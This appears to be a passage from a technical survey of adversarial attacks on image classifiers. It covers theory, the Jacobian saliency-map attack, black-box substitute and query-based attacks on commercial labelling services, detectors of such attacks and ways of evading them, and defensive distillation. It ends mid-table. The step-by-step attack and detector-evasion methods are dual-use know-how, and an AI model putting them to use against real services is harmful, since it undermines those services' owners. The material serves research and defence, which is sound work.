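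Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already, or has a misclassified image within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the greatest density of the class, which is 1 if its images are spread evenly over all possible images. In that case, ε = 1 gives a probability of 99.97%. A distance of 1 is small, since an all-black and an all-white MNIST image are 28 apart.

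Real images are far from evenly spread, and the guarantee depends heavily on U. If a class of digits used only half the brightness range of each pixel, U would be 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 9.3. By comparison, changing every pixel by 0.25, which is plainly visible, has an L2 norm of only 7. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) likewise states that errors become almost certain as the dimension grows, provided that U stays bounded. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the distribution of the data rather than its dimension.

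Ilyas and colleagues point out that a general barrier of this kind cannot be the full explanation, because training can make networks reasonably robust on the same images. The geometry doesn't explain transfer either. It implies that most images have an error nearby, but the errors of two classifiers could lie in quite different directions.

Other proofs deal with specific kinds of network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but gave neither the smallest distance to one nor a way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) supplied both. It proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step changes such a network's answer. For typical inputs, the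 step is essentially as short as possible, with a length proportional to the length of the input divided by √d, where d is the number of input values.

Their proof sketch, which uses a continuous path instead of a single step, needs three facts about a network whose answer is the sign of its output. With high probability, the output is no larger than some number a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Someone who follows the gradient downhill for that distance from a positive output lowers it by at least

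(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the answer changes. The argument works because the output is nearly linear over the distance that matters, just as Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed.

However, "most" in the title refers to networks with randomly drawn weights. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, so it cannot explain what adversarial training changes. It deals with only two labels and requires a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow much from one to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which rules out the standard ReLU, max(0, z), but not its smooth variants. The theorem also gives no reason to expect transfer, because two linear classifiers with independent random weights point in nearly unrelated directions. A change aligned with one would affect the other little more than random noise does.

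### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers suggest that networks may be vulnerable to these attacks because of how they store concepts. A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts' directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, a layer with two dimensions can hold three concepts 120 degrees apart. Raising one by 1 then lowers each of the others by 0.5. With thousands of concepts, an attacker can look for an input change that makes many of these side effects add up.

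Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap in artificial tasks and found that superposition alone was enough to make a network vulnerable. They also propose it as the reason attacks transfer between networks, which would follow if networks trained on similar data arrange their concepts in similar ways. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in toy models, changing the superposition changed the robustness, and adversarial training changed the superposition. On ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only the second effect. That fits the theory, but adversarial training changes much else in a network, so the evidence that superposition causes the errors comes from toy models.

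Salvatore and colleagues instead measured the set of images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They started with images of random noise, followed the gradient until the network's confidence reached that level, and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions. Real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 by the same measure. If the set of images that a network confidently labels "cat" fills almost the whole space, every picture of a dog must be close to that set.

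Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar in 2014, when a maxout network confidently recognised digits in 98.35% of images of pure noise.

Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the networks that resisted attack better had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. This fits with what adversarial training does. They also found that regions of higher dimension lay closer to the starting noise, but this is partly a product of the method. If a short move is enough to reach a class region, the final image is still almost entirely noise, and noise varies in every direction. The high dimension may then be just another measure of how easily the network changes its answer. Large class regions also wouldn't explain transfer by themselves, because two networks could each have a "cat" region close to the same dog but in different directions.

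## A few altered pixels and a chosen label (Penn State and US Army Research Laboratory, 2015)

The attack that Papernot and colleagues designed in 2015 changes a few pixels as much as possible and leaves most alone, whereas L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method make faint changes to nearly the whole image. It is white-box and targeted. Later writers usually call it the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). Three of the six researchers worked at Penn State and one at the US Army Research Laboratory, which sponsored the work.

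### A network that learns AND

The researchers first tried the idea on a network small enough to plot. It had two inputs between 0 and 1, a hidden layer of two neurons, and one output. They trained it to compute AND, so the output should be 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Inputs in between count as the nearest whole number, so 0.7 and 0.3 should give 0.

For the inputs (1, 0.37), the trained network's output is 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. Raising the second input by 0.06, to 0.43, changes the output to 0.95, which rounds to 1. The correct answer is still 0, because 0.43 also rounds to 0.

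Between these two points the output rises with an average slope of 14. Near (1, 0) the output is almost flat, so a change of the same size has little effect there. An attacker who computes the slopes can therefore tell which inputs are worth changing and which starting points will be hard to attack.

The example is somewhat artificial because all the training data came from the four corners, where each input is exactly 0 or 1. The data therefore didn't determine whether the network should switch at 0.5 or at 0.4. The example still shows how abruptly even a tiny network can switch from one answer to another.

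### Scoring the pixels

A digit classifier with 784 inputs and ten outputs has 7,840 such slopes. Papernot and colleagues call the full table the forward derivative, and mathematicians call it the Jacobian. The entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which output j changes with input i. Earlier attacks on deep networks used the gradient of the error, a single number that combines all the outputs. The Jacobian keeps the outputs separate, so the attacker can see how each pixel affects each label.

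The entries come from the chain rule, one layer at a time, starting at the input. For a neuron with weights w, bias b and activation function f, whose inputs are the previous layer's outputs h, the slope is

f′(w·h + b) × (w · ∂h/∂xᵢ)

where f′ is the slope of the activation function. For the AND network, this gives the same formula that Biggio and colleagues had used against PDF detectors two years earlier. Papernot and colleagues describe their approach as "much more powerful" than earlier gradient methods, but the derivative itself was not new. The new part was the way they used it to choose pixels.

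Raising a pixel helps the attacker if it raises the output for the target label t and lowers the outputs for the other labels. The saliency score of pixel i is

- 0, if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0
- ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, otherwise

Suppose an attacker wants to turn a 3 into a 7 and compares three pixels:

| Pixel | Effect on the output for 7 | Total effect on the other nine outputs | Saliency score |
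|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| B | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| C | +1.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

The attacker chooses pixel A. Pixel B raises the output for 7 more than A does, but it hardly lowers the outputs for the other labels. Pixel C raises the output for 7 the most, but it scores zero because it also raises the combined output for the other labels.

Rejecting C looks like a mistake, and Carlini and Wagner criticise the rule for this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The sum gives the same weight to the closest rival and to a label with almost no chance of winning. If a pixel raised the target's output by 10 and the least likely label's output by 15, the attack would not change that pixel.

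The problem arises because the attack uses the network's raw scores, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If it used the probabilities instead, which add up to 1, any rise in the target's probability would come with an equal total fall in the others. The saliency score would then be the square of the target's slope, and no pixel could behave like C. Papernot and colleagues chose the raw scores because the softmax produced extreme slopes, and they reported better results with raw scores. Carlini and Wagner found the opposite on MNIST, where the attack changed an average of 56 pixels with raw scores and 45 with probabilities. On CIFAR-10, raw scores worked better, with 58 changes compared with 110 for probabilities.

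### Choosing pixels in pairs

Very few pixels pass both tests alone, so the attack scores them in pairs. It adds the two pixels' effects before applying the rule, so one pixel can make up for the other failing a test. In an example from the paper, the first pixel changes the target by +5 and the other labels by +0.1, while the second changes the target by −0.5 and the other labels by −6. Each would score zero alone. Together they change the target by +4.5 and the other labels by −5.9, for a score of about 26.6.

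The full attack is a loop:

1. Compute the forward derivative for the current image.
2. Score every pair of available pixels and pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to 1, the maximum.
4. Remove them from the search, since they can't go any higher.
5. Stop if the network now returns the target label, if the number of changed pixels has reached a cap, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise, return to step 1.

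In the main experiment, the attack could change at most 14.5% of the image's pixels, which allowed 56 rounds, or 112 pixels. The attack never undoes a change, even one that turns out to be useless. This saves time, but it may change more pixels than necessary.

### Turning any digit into any other

The target model was based on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading handwriting, and classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network misclassify every image as each of the nine other digits. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second. The success rate was 97.05% for both the training and the test images, so the network was no more robust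 to changes in images it had trained on.

Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in only 64.7% of cases. The researchers suggested that removing pixels leaves the network with less information. Most of a digit image is already black, so there is also less to darken.

Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to change into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. Other digits were easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9, but very hard to turn into a 1 or 7. The attack could only add bright pixels, and a 1 or a 7 has few of them, which may partly explain these differences.

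Papernot and colleagues had a different explanation. They followed the probabilities during each attack and found that the hard pairs needed more changes to get away from the original label. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of changes for every pair. They linked the extra changes to the network's greater confidence in some digits than in others. That would explain why the starting digit matters, but it is less clear why the target would matter.

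To give each pair a single hardness value, they repeated the attack with nine limits on the share of pixels it could change, between 0.3% and 38.3%. They plotted the average percentage of pixels changed against the success rate and took the area under the curve. If the success rate rises from 40% to 60% while the average change rises from 2% to 3%, that part of the curve adds 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 to the hardness.

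They also wanted to predict hardness without running the attack. Their measure, the adversarial distance, is 1 minus the share of pixels with a positive saliency score at the first step. If 78 of the 784 pixels could help the attacker, the distance is about 0.9. The average distances for each digit pair formed a pattern much like that of the hardness values, but the paper does not report a correlation between the two. The measure depends on this attack's scoring rule, so it may predict hardness poorly for other attacks.

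In a preliminary test, adversarial training gave modest protection. After the researchers added 18,000 adversarial digits to the training set, the attack had to change 37.5% more pixels on average, and its success rate fell by 7.2%.

### Could people still read the digits?

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each image, participants answered whether it was a digit and, if so, which one. (The three groups add up to 461, so some people apparently took part more than once.)

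| Images | Participants | Judged to be a digit | Digit named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels set to the maximum | 184, for this row and the next | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels set to the maximum | | not given | 71% |
| Pixels changed by varying amounts | 203 | 96% | 95% |

The 14.29% threshold equals 112 pixels, which was the limit in the main experiment. So people could still read most of the altered digits, though they misread about five more per hundred than with unaltered digits.

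Papernot and colleagues go further and write that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". Their study didn't test this, because they asked which digit people saw, not whether the image looked altered.

### Few changes, but large ones

Changing an average of 32 pixels gives a small L0 norm, but turning even one pixel from black to white gives an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. If all 32 pixels go from black to white, the L2 norm is √32, or about 5.7, more than three times the typical L-BFGS change on MNIST.

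The result is a scattering of bright dots on a dark background. In the researchers' tests, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in altered digits than in ordinary ones, so a simple program could have caught the altered digits. The researchers saw no reason to assume that this check would work on other kinds of image.

An attacker can make fainter changes by altering more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, tested a version of the attack that can brighten or darken pixels and stops at any wrong label. With full-strength changes, it altered an average of 14.9 pixels in MNIST images of handwritten digits, with an L2 norm of 3.04. When they used steps of 0.1 and let no pixel move by more than 0.5, it altered 31.5 pixels, but the L2 norm fell to 1.71. The success rate dropped only from 100% to 98.2%. Wiyatno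 and Xu thought the digits with fainter changes looked more like the originals, though they didn't test this with other people.

L0 may be a better measure for inputs other than images. Papernot and colleagues expected their method to be useful for attacking malware detectors, because a program file is harder to alter than an image.

### Large images and later attacks

Searching over pairs of pixels becomes impractical on photographs. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 268,203 input values, which make about 36 billion pairs, and the attack would have to score every pair in every round. Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on ImageNet, and its success rate fell sharply without the pair search.

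The forward derivative also takes a lot of computation. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that the amount grows with the number of inputs times the number of labels, which other researchers had largely overlooked. With 1,000 labels, the same classifier would need a table of 268 million slopes. But the saliency score strictly needs only two gradients, one for the target's output and one for the sum of the others, so the pair search is the more serious obstacle.

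Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack works in the other direction. It starts with every pixel open to change, finds a successful change with a small L2 norm, and then freezes the pixel that contributed least. It repeats this until it can no longer find a successful change. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, it needed to change 16 pixels on average, about a third as many as the saliency-map attack in the same test. On ImageNet, it needed to change 410 pixels on average to reach a random label and 48 to reach any wrong label.

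The two attacks also give different results on a blank image. Papernot and colleagues found that theirs produced recognisable versions of 0, 2, 3 and 5, as if the image had to resemble the target digit. None of the results from Carlini and Wagner's attack looked like a digit, so the resemblance in the Papernot results was a by-product of an inefficient search.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, found a way to use a gradient to reduce the number of changed values. The L0 norm, which counts those values, has no useful gradient because each value counts as either 0 or 1. They replaced each 0 or 1 with δ²/(δ² + 0.001), where δ is the change to that value, so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.001 as about 0.001. The attack also resets the smallest changes to zero as it runs. On a standard ImageNet network, it needed a median of only five changed values and took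 about a second per image, though any wrong label counted as success.

A more basic weakness is that a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, while the saliency-map attack moves each pixel all the way to its limit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how well slopes predict the effect of these full-size changes. Across five ImageNet networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the predictions were almost useless. The paper's own attack still uses slopes to suggest which pixels to swap, but it keeps a swap only if the image moves closer to a wrong label. With 50 pixels altered per image, a standard ImageNet network classified only 3.3% of photographs correctly, and four networks trained to resist attacks classified between 4.0% and 26.4% correctly.

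In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) fooled networks by changing a single pixel, without using slopes. Their black-box attack used differential evolution, a search that repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Changing one pixel was enough to give at least one wrong label to 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images, but only 16.04% of ImageNet images.

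## Attacks on online services with no inside knowledge (2016)

A company that offers a classifier over the internet usually keeps its weights and training data secret, so an outsider cannot compute its gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked such services using only the labels the services returned. In their untargeted attack, the attacker knows roughly what the model does, for example that it reads handwritten digits, and can send it images. Five of the six researchers had designed the saliency-map attack the year before, and the sixth was Ian Goodfellow. The US Army and Google helped fund the work.

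Biggio and colleagues had already fooled a PDF detector in 2013 by training a substitute on 100 files the detector had labelled. But 100 examples are very few for training a deep network, and collecting thousands of labelled ones is expensive. The new idea was to make the extra examples artificially, using the half-trained substitute to choose which images to send to the service next.

### Training the substitute

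An attacker cannot copy the target model by asking about every possible image. With 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ of them. Papernot and colleagues tried sending random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. They therefore started from a few real images and worked outwards:

1. Collect a small set of seed images, such as ten of each digit.
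2. Send them to the target model and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute on the labelled images. The attacker has to guess a suitable type of network, but a convolutional network is a sensible choice for pictures.
4. For each image, find how the substitute's output for the recorded label changes with each pixel. Make a new image by moving every pixel 0.1 in the direction that raises this output.
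5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The new image in step 4 is

x + λ · sign(∇ₓFₗ)

where l is the target model's label for x, Fₗ is the substitute's probability for that label, and λ is 0.1. This is a fast gradient sign step in reverse, since it makes the substitute more confident in the label instead of less. The step follows the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, because those are where it most needs more labelled examples. The researchers later got better copies by switching the sign of λ every few rounds. They suggested that repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond black or white, where they have to be cut back to the valid range.

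Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 seeds into 6,400 images. The attacker then has a network with known weights and can use any white-box method to make adversarial examples on it. The attacker sends these examples to the target model, relying entirely on transfer to fool it.

### Digits at MetaMind

MetaMind ran an online service that trained deep networks on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images, and after 36 hours the service had trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. The service would label any image they sent but did not reveal the network's layout or weights.

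The researchers trained one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They then applied the fast gradient sign method to each substitute, using all 10,000 MNIST test images and an ε of 0.3.

| Seeds | Substitute's accuracy at the start | Accuracy after six rounds | Altered digits that MetaMind misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test images | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
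| 100 hand-drawn digits | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The first result might have depended on the close resemblance between MNIST test images and the images MetaMind's network had learned from. The second row shows that the attack worked nearly as well with hand-drawn digits from outside MNIST. Although the substitute misread a third of ordinary digits, it had learned enough about which input changes would fool the target.

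As ε increased, MetaMind's network mislabelled more and more of the images as 4 or 8, although the attacker had not chosen these labels. At an ε of 0.25, it classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s.

An ε of 0.3 is slightly larger than the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on digits, and the changes are easy to see. Papernot and colleagues say that people can still recognise the digits. They had tested this for the saliency-map attack but did not test it here. Against a digit network on their own computer, the success rate rose from 22.35% at an ε of 0.25 to 85.22% at 0.5.

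### Does a better copy make a better attack?

The researchers also attacked a network that recognised 43 types of German traffic sign. They had trained this network themselves and ran it locally, not as an online service, but the attack used only the labels it output. Three substitutes, trained from 500 or 1,000 seed images, produced examples that the target misread 64.24% to 69.03% of the time at an ε of 0.3.

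That ε is not comparable with the one for digits, because the researchers had divided the pixel values by their standard deviation. For values between 0 and 1, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so an ε of 0.3 was at most 15% of the full brightness range.

Two of the three substitutes reached 71.42% accuracy and the third reached 60.12%, yet the third fooled the target about as often as the others or more often. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly correlated with its success. In their digit experiments, however, the correlation was about 0.88 across nine substitutes with different layouts, whose accuracies ranged from 68.99% to 82.81% and whose attack success rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%.

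Much of that correlation comes from the three substitutes without convolutional layers, which copied the target less accurately and fooled it least often. The most successful substitute had exactly the same layout as the target. The researchers describe the effect of layout as limited, and the gaps between substitutes narrowed with larger input changes. But at the size of change used in this comparison, a poor guess about the type of network reduced the attacker's successes by up to a third.

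They also looked for the cause of transfer by comparing the signs of the substitute's and the target's gradients. If the signs are the same, the fast gradient sign method makes the same change on both networks. Unrelated signs would agree at about half of the pixels. The substitute and the target agreed more often than that near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and the agreement grew during training. The agreement was statistically significant for every substitute, but a higher score on the statistical test didn't always mean a more successful attack. The substitute with the target's layout had the lowest score, 61,403, yet it fooled the target more often than one that scored 88,813.

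### Amazon and Google

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the attack to other kinds of classifier. They first had to reduce the number of queries, because doubling quickly becomes expensive and a service may charge for each answer or notice a flood of requests. Starting from 100 seeds, ten rounds require

100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 queries

Their remedy was reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. For the first three rounds the set doubles as before. In each later round, the attacker draws 400 images at random and makes new versions of only those. Ten rounds then require

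100 × 2³ + 400 × (10 − 3) = 3,600 queries

The saving only slightly reduced the substitute's agreement with its target. A deep substitute trained in the original way gave the same label as a deep target for 78.01% of test digits. Switching the sign of the step raised this to 89.28%, and adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%.

The researchers then uploaded MNIST to Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction service, which each trained a classifier that was about 92% accurate. Amazon also returned confidence values, which the researchers ignored. They attacked each classifier using two substitutes, a deep neural network and a logistic regression (a linear classifier followed by a softmax). The table shows the share of altered digits that each service misclassified at an ε of 0.3. The attacks with 2,000 queries used both improvements.

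| Queries | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, deep substitute | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

After the experiment, the researchers learned from Amazon's documentation that the service used logistic regression. The 96.19% therefore comes from attacking a linear classifier with a linear copy of it, and Goodfellow had already shown in 2014 that linear classifiers fail almost completely under a change of this size. Google had not disclosed its method, so attacking its service was a better test against an unknown model. That result isn't evidence about deep networks either, because nobody outside Google knew whether the model was one.

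Separate tests in *Transferability in Machine Learning* suggest that some types of model are much easier to fool than others. A support vector machine misread 91.43% of the examples made using a logistic regression, and a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, misread 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, misreading between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which model was used to make them. Combining five kinds of classifier in a vote gave only partial protection, as the combination still misread 44.14% of the examples made using the logistic regression.

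In all three attacks on online services, the researchers supplied the training data and created the target model in their own accounts. The tests were still blind because the researchers could not see inside the models. They told the three companies about the results. But a digit classifier trained on a public collection is much easier to imitate than a company's own product, which may have been trained on millions of private photographs and recognise thousands of objects. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) lists two continuing drawbacks of substitute models: the attacker's training data must closely resemble the target's, and imitating a model trained on something like ImageNet takes a lot of computation.

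### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker can also do without a substitute. If the target model returns probabilities, the attacker can alter one pixel slightly and measure how the probabilities change. For the four-pixel classifier in the background section, the probability of A is 60.6% when the third pixel is 0.51 and 59.1% when it is 0.49. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives a slope of about 0.72, which matches the exact calculation.

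Making two queries per pixel is manageable for a four-pixel image but not for a photograph. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) calculates that one full gradient for a standard ImageNet network would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries. In 2017, Chen and colleagues made the method more practical by updating only some of the pixels at a time, but they ran only untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

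Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once in random directions. For each direction u, they asked for the probability P of the label they wanted, at a point slightly forwards and a point slightly backwards. Their estimate of the gradient was

(1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where n is the number of directions and σ, the distance moved, was 0.001. A direction that raises the probability counts positively, one that lowers it counts negatively, and one that makes no difference drops out. The estimate is rough, but the attack only uses the sign at each pixel, takes a small step and estimates again.

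Many services don't return a full list of probabilities, so Ilyas and colleagues designed two other versions of their attack. If the service returns only the top label and its score, the attack starts from a photograph that already has the wanted label, such as "dog". It gradually changes the photograph to look more like the original image, making corrections along the way to keep the label. If the service returns only a label, the attack sends 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and uses the number that keep the wanted label in place of the missing score.

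They tested all three versions on an ImageNet network with random target labels and an ε of 0.05, about 13 of the 256 brightness levels.

| What the target model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Clarifai, an image-recognition company, then charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the three median query counts would cost about $22, $113 and $6,500 per image. Hiding the scores made a targeted attack far more expensive but did not prevent it.

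Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which labels photographs for paying customers. It was a harder target than the Google service of 2016, because Google had trained the model on its own data and the attackers didn't have a full list of its labels. They altered a photograph of skiers, with an ε of 0.1, until the service returned "dog" with a score of 91%. It also returned "snow" and "winter", so it still recognised some of the scene. The paper gives only this one example and no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not that it is reliable.

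The best comparable result with substitute networks came from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017), which describes an attack on Clarifai using examples made on several ImageNet networks together, without querying the service to learn from it. According to Ilyas and colleagues, only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. Substitute networks seem much better for causing some error than for causing a particular one.

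### Labels only, a few dozen queries

Later research has concentrated on attackers who see only the top label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) says this is because such attacks need so little feedback that a company cannot protect its model just by hiding the details. One of the paper's attacks uses gradients from substitute models to improve the estimates made from queries.

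Many recent attacks use the same kind of change as the fast gradient sign method. The attacker picks a pattern of pixels to brighten and darken, then finds how strongly it must be applied before the label changes. The attacker needs to see only the label, because they can find this strength by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. They then swap brightening and darkening in one block of pixels and keep the new pattern if it changes the label at a lower strength.

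In the four-pixel grey image, for example, darkening every pixel changes the label from A to B at a distance of 0.2. Brightening the second pixel instead reduces the distance to 0.1, and brightening the fourth as well reduces it to 0.05. Reversing the first pixel would make the image more like A, so the attacker rejects that change. The search ends with the fast gradient sign pattern, although the attacker has never seen a gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such searches approach the fast gradient sign method as the number of queries grows.

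Their own attack saves queries by choosing a better starting pattern, based on which coarse and fine details networks tend to be sensitive to. It then finds patches where every change has the same sign and reverses each patch as a whole. Against a standard ImageNet network at an ε of 0.05, it changed the label of 55% of 200 photographs within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for the best earlier method. It succeeded on all of them within 3,000 queries, with a median of 39 queries. It was less successful against a large CLIP network trained on images and text together, fooling it on 39.5% of photographs within 50 queries and 88.5% within 3,000.

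Liu and colleagues also report that 10 to 20 queries were typically enough to fool four commercial labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision. These attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as success, which is much easier than getting a photo of skiers labelled as a dog. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, even confusing two similar breeds of dog counts.

Forcing a model to give a label the attacker has chosen still takes many queries. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, tested these targeted attacks in a setting where the attacker sees only the model's labels. On ImageNet, an existing search that works well for untargeted attacks never reached the chosen label within 5,000 queries. The difficulty is finding any pattern of changes that leads to that label, so they started from a photograph that already had it. They noted whether each of its pixels was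 brighter or darker than in the original image and used those signs as the pattern. If the pattern failed when tested with one query, they rotated, cropped or recoloured the photograph and tried again.

The attack succeeded on 17.1% of ImageNet photographs within 500 queries and on 40.2% within 5,000, but with an ε of 0.2, four times the limit Ilyas and colleagues had used. Giving the attacker 30 photographs of the wanted class instead of one raised the success rate within 5,000 queries to 77.4%. On the small CIFAR-10 images, with an ε of 0.03, the attack succeeded 81.0% of the time within 5,000 queries, but only 5.7% of the time against a model that had been through adversarial training.

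Counting queries per image can make the older method, training a substitute, look worse than it is, because query-based attacks start again with every new image. Liu and colleagues' attack needed an average of 180 queries per photograph, or 1.8 million for 10,000 photographs. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train a substitute and could then alter 10,000 digits without querying the target again. Because a substitute needs queries only during training, it suits an attacker with many images, provided that the target is simple enough to imitate.

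### Can a service spot the attacker?

A query-based attack sends many versions of nearly the same picture, which customers rarely do. The first detectors looked for similar queries from the same account. Papernot and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that several people could divide the queries among themselves. One attacker with several accounts can do the same. A later system, Blacklight, therefore compares queries from all accounts. It cuts each image into segments, computes a short code for each segment and looks for matching codes among past queries.

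Lee and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this approach. First, an attacker can make small changes that alter the codes but leave the pictures similar, which is how Lee and colleagues got past Blacklight. Second, innocent customers also send similar pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera. Their own detector adds secret random values to the codes so attackers can't predict them. It then examines how the target model's probabilities change from one query to the next. In an attack, each query depends on the results of earlier ones, which leaves a pattern over time that ordinary camera frames should not have.

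In tests, the detector caught up to 100% of the attacks and raised false alarms on at most 6% of innocent sequences. The corresponding figures for other recent systems were 97% and 42%. Even 6% is a lot for a busy service, because if one sequence in a thousand were an attack, there would be about 60 false alarms for every attack caught.

The tests included older query-based attacks, which can send thousands of similar images, and newer ones designed to avoid detection. An attack that often finishes within 40 queries leaves any such detector far fewer images to compare. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

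## A defence and the attack that broke it (2015–2018)

Four of the researchers who designed the saliency-map attack proposed a defence against it. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that a training method they called defensive distillation cut the attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%, with hardly any loss of accuracy on unaltered ones. The method worked with existing types of network and did not slow them down once trained. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, fooled networks trained this way on every attempt.

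### Training on softened answers

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network. A smaller network learns from the large network's probabilities instead of the plain labels, because the probabilities carry more information. If the large network gives an untidy 7 a 60% probability of being a 7 and a 40% probability of being a 1, the smaller network can learn that the two digits look alike.

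A trained network usually puts nearly all its probability on one label, which hides this information. Distillation therefore divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. The probability of label i becomes

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ / T)

where zᵢ is the score for label i. Scores of 10, 6 and 0 give probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.004% at the usual temperature of 1. At a temperature of 20, they give 41%, 34% and 25%. The order of the labels is the same at any temperature.

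Defensive distillation keeps the second network the same size as the first:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network with the same layout on the same images and at the same temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

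Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to be smoother, so that small changes to the input would have less effect. They argued that, for given scores, a higher temperature makes every probability change more slowly as any pixel changes. This is wrong for a confident network. For example, with two labels and a score gap of 10, the probability changes 0.00005 times as fast as the gap at a temperature of 1, and 0.021 times as fast at a temperature of 5.

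The argument also doesn't cover step 4. The researchers supposed that the weights would stay insensitive after the temperature returned to 1, and left the analysis for later. They also noted that a perfectly trained second network would reproduce the first, so any improvement had to come from imperfect training.

### The claimed fall in attack success

The researchers took 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to get every image misclassified as each of the nine other labels. The saliency-map attack could change at most 112 input values.

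| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
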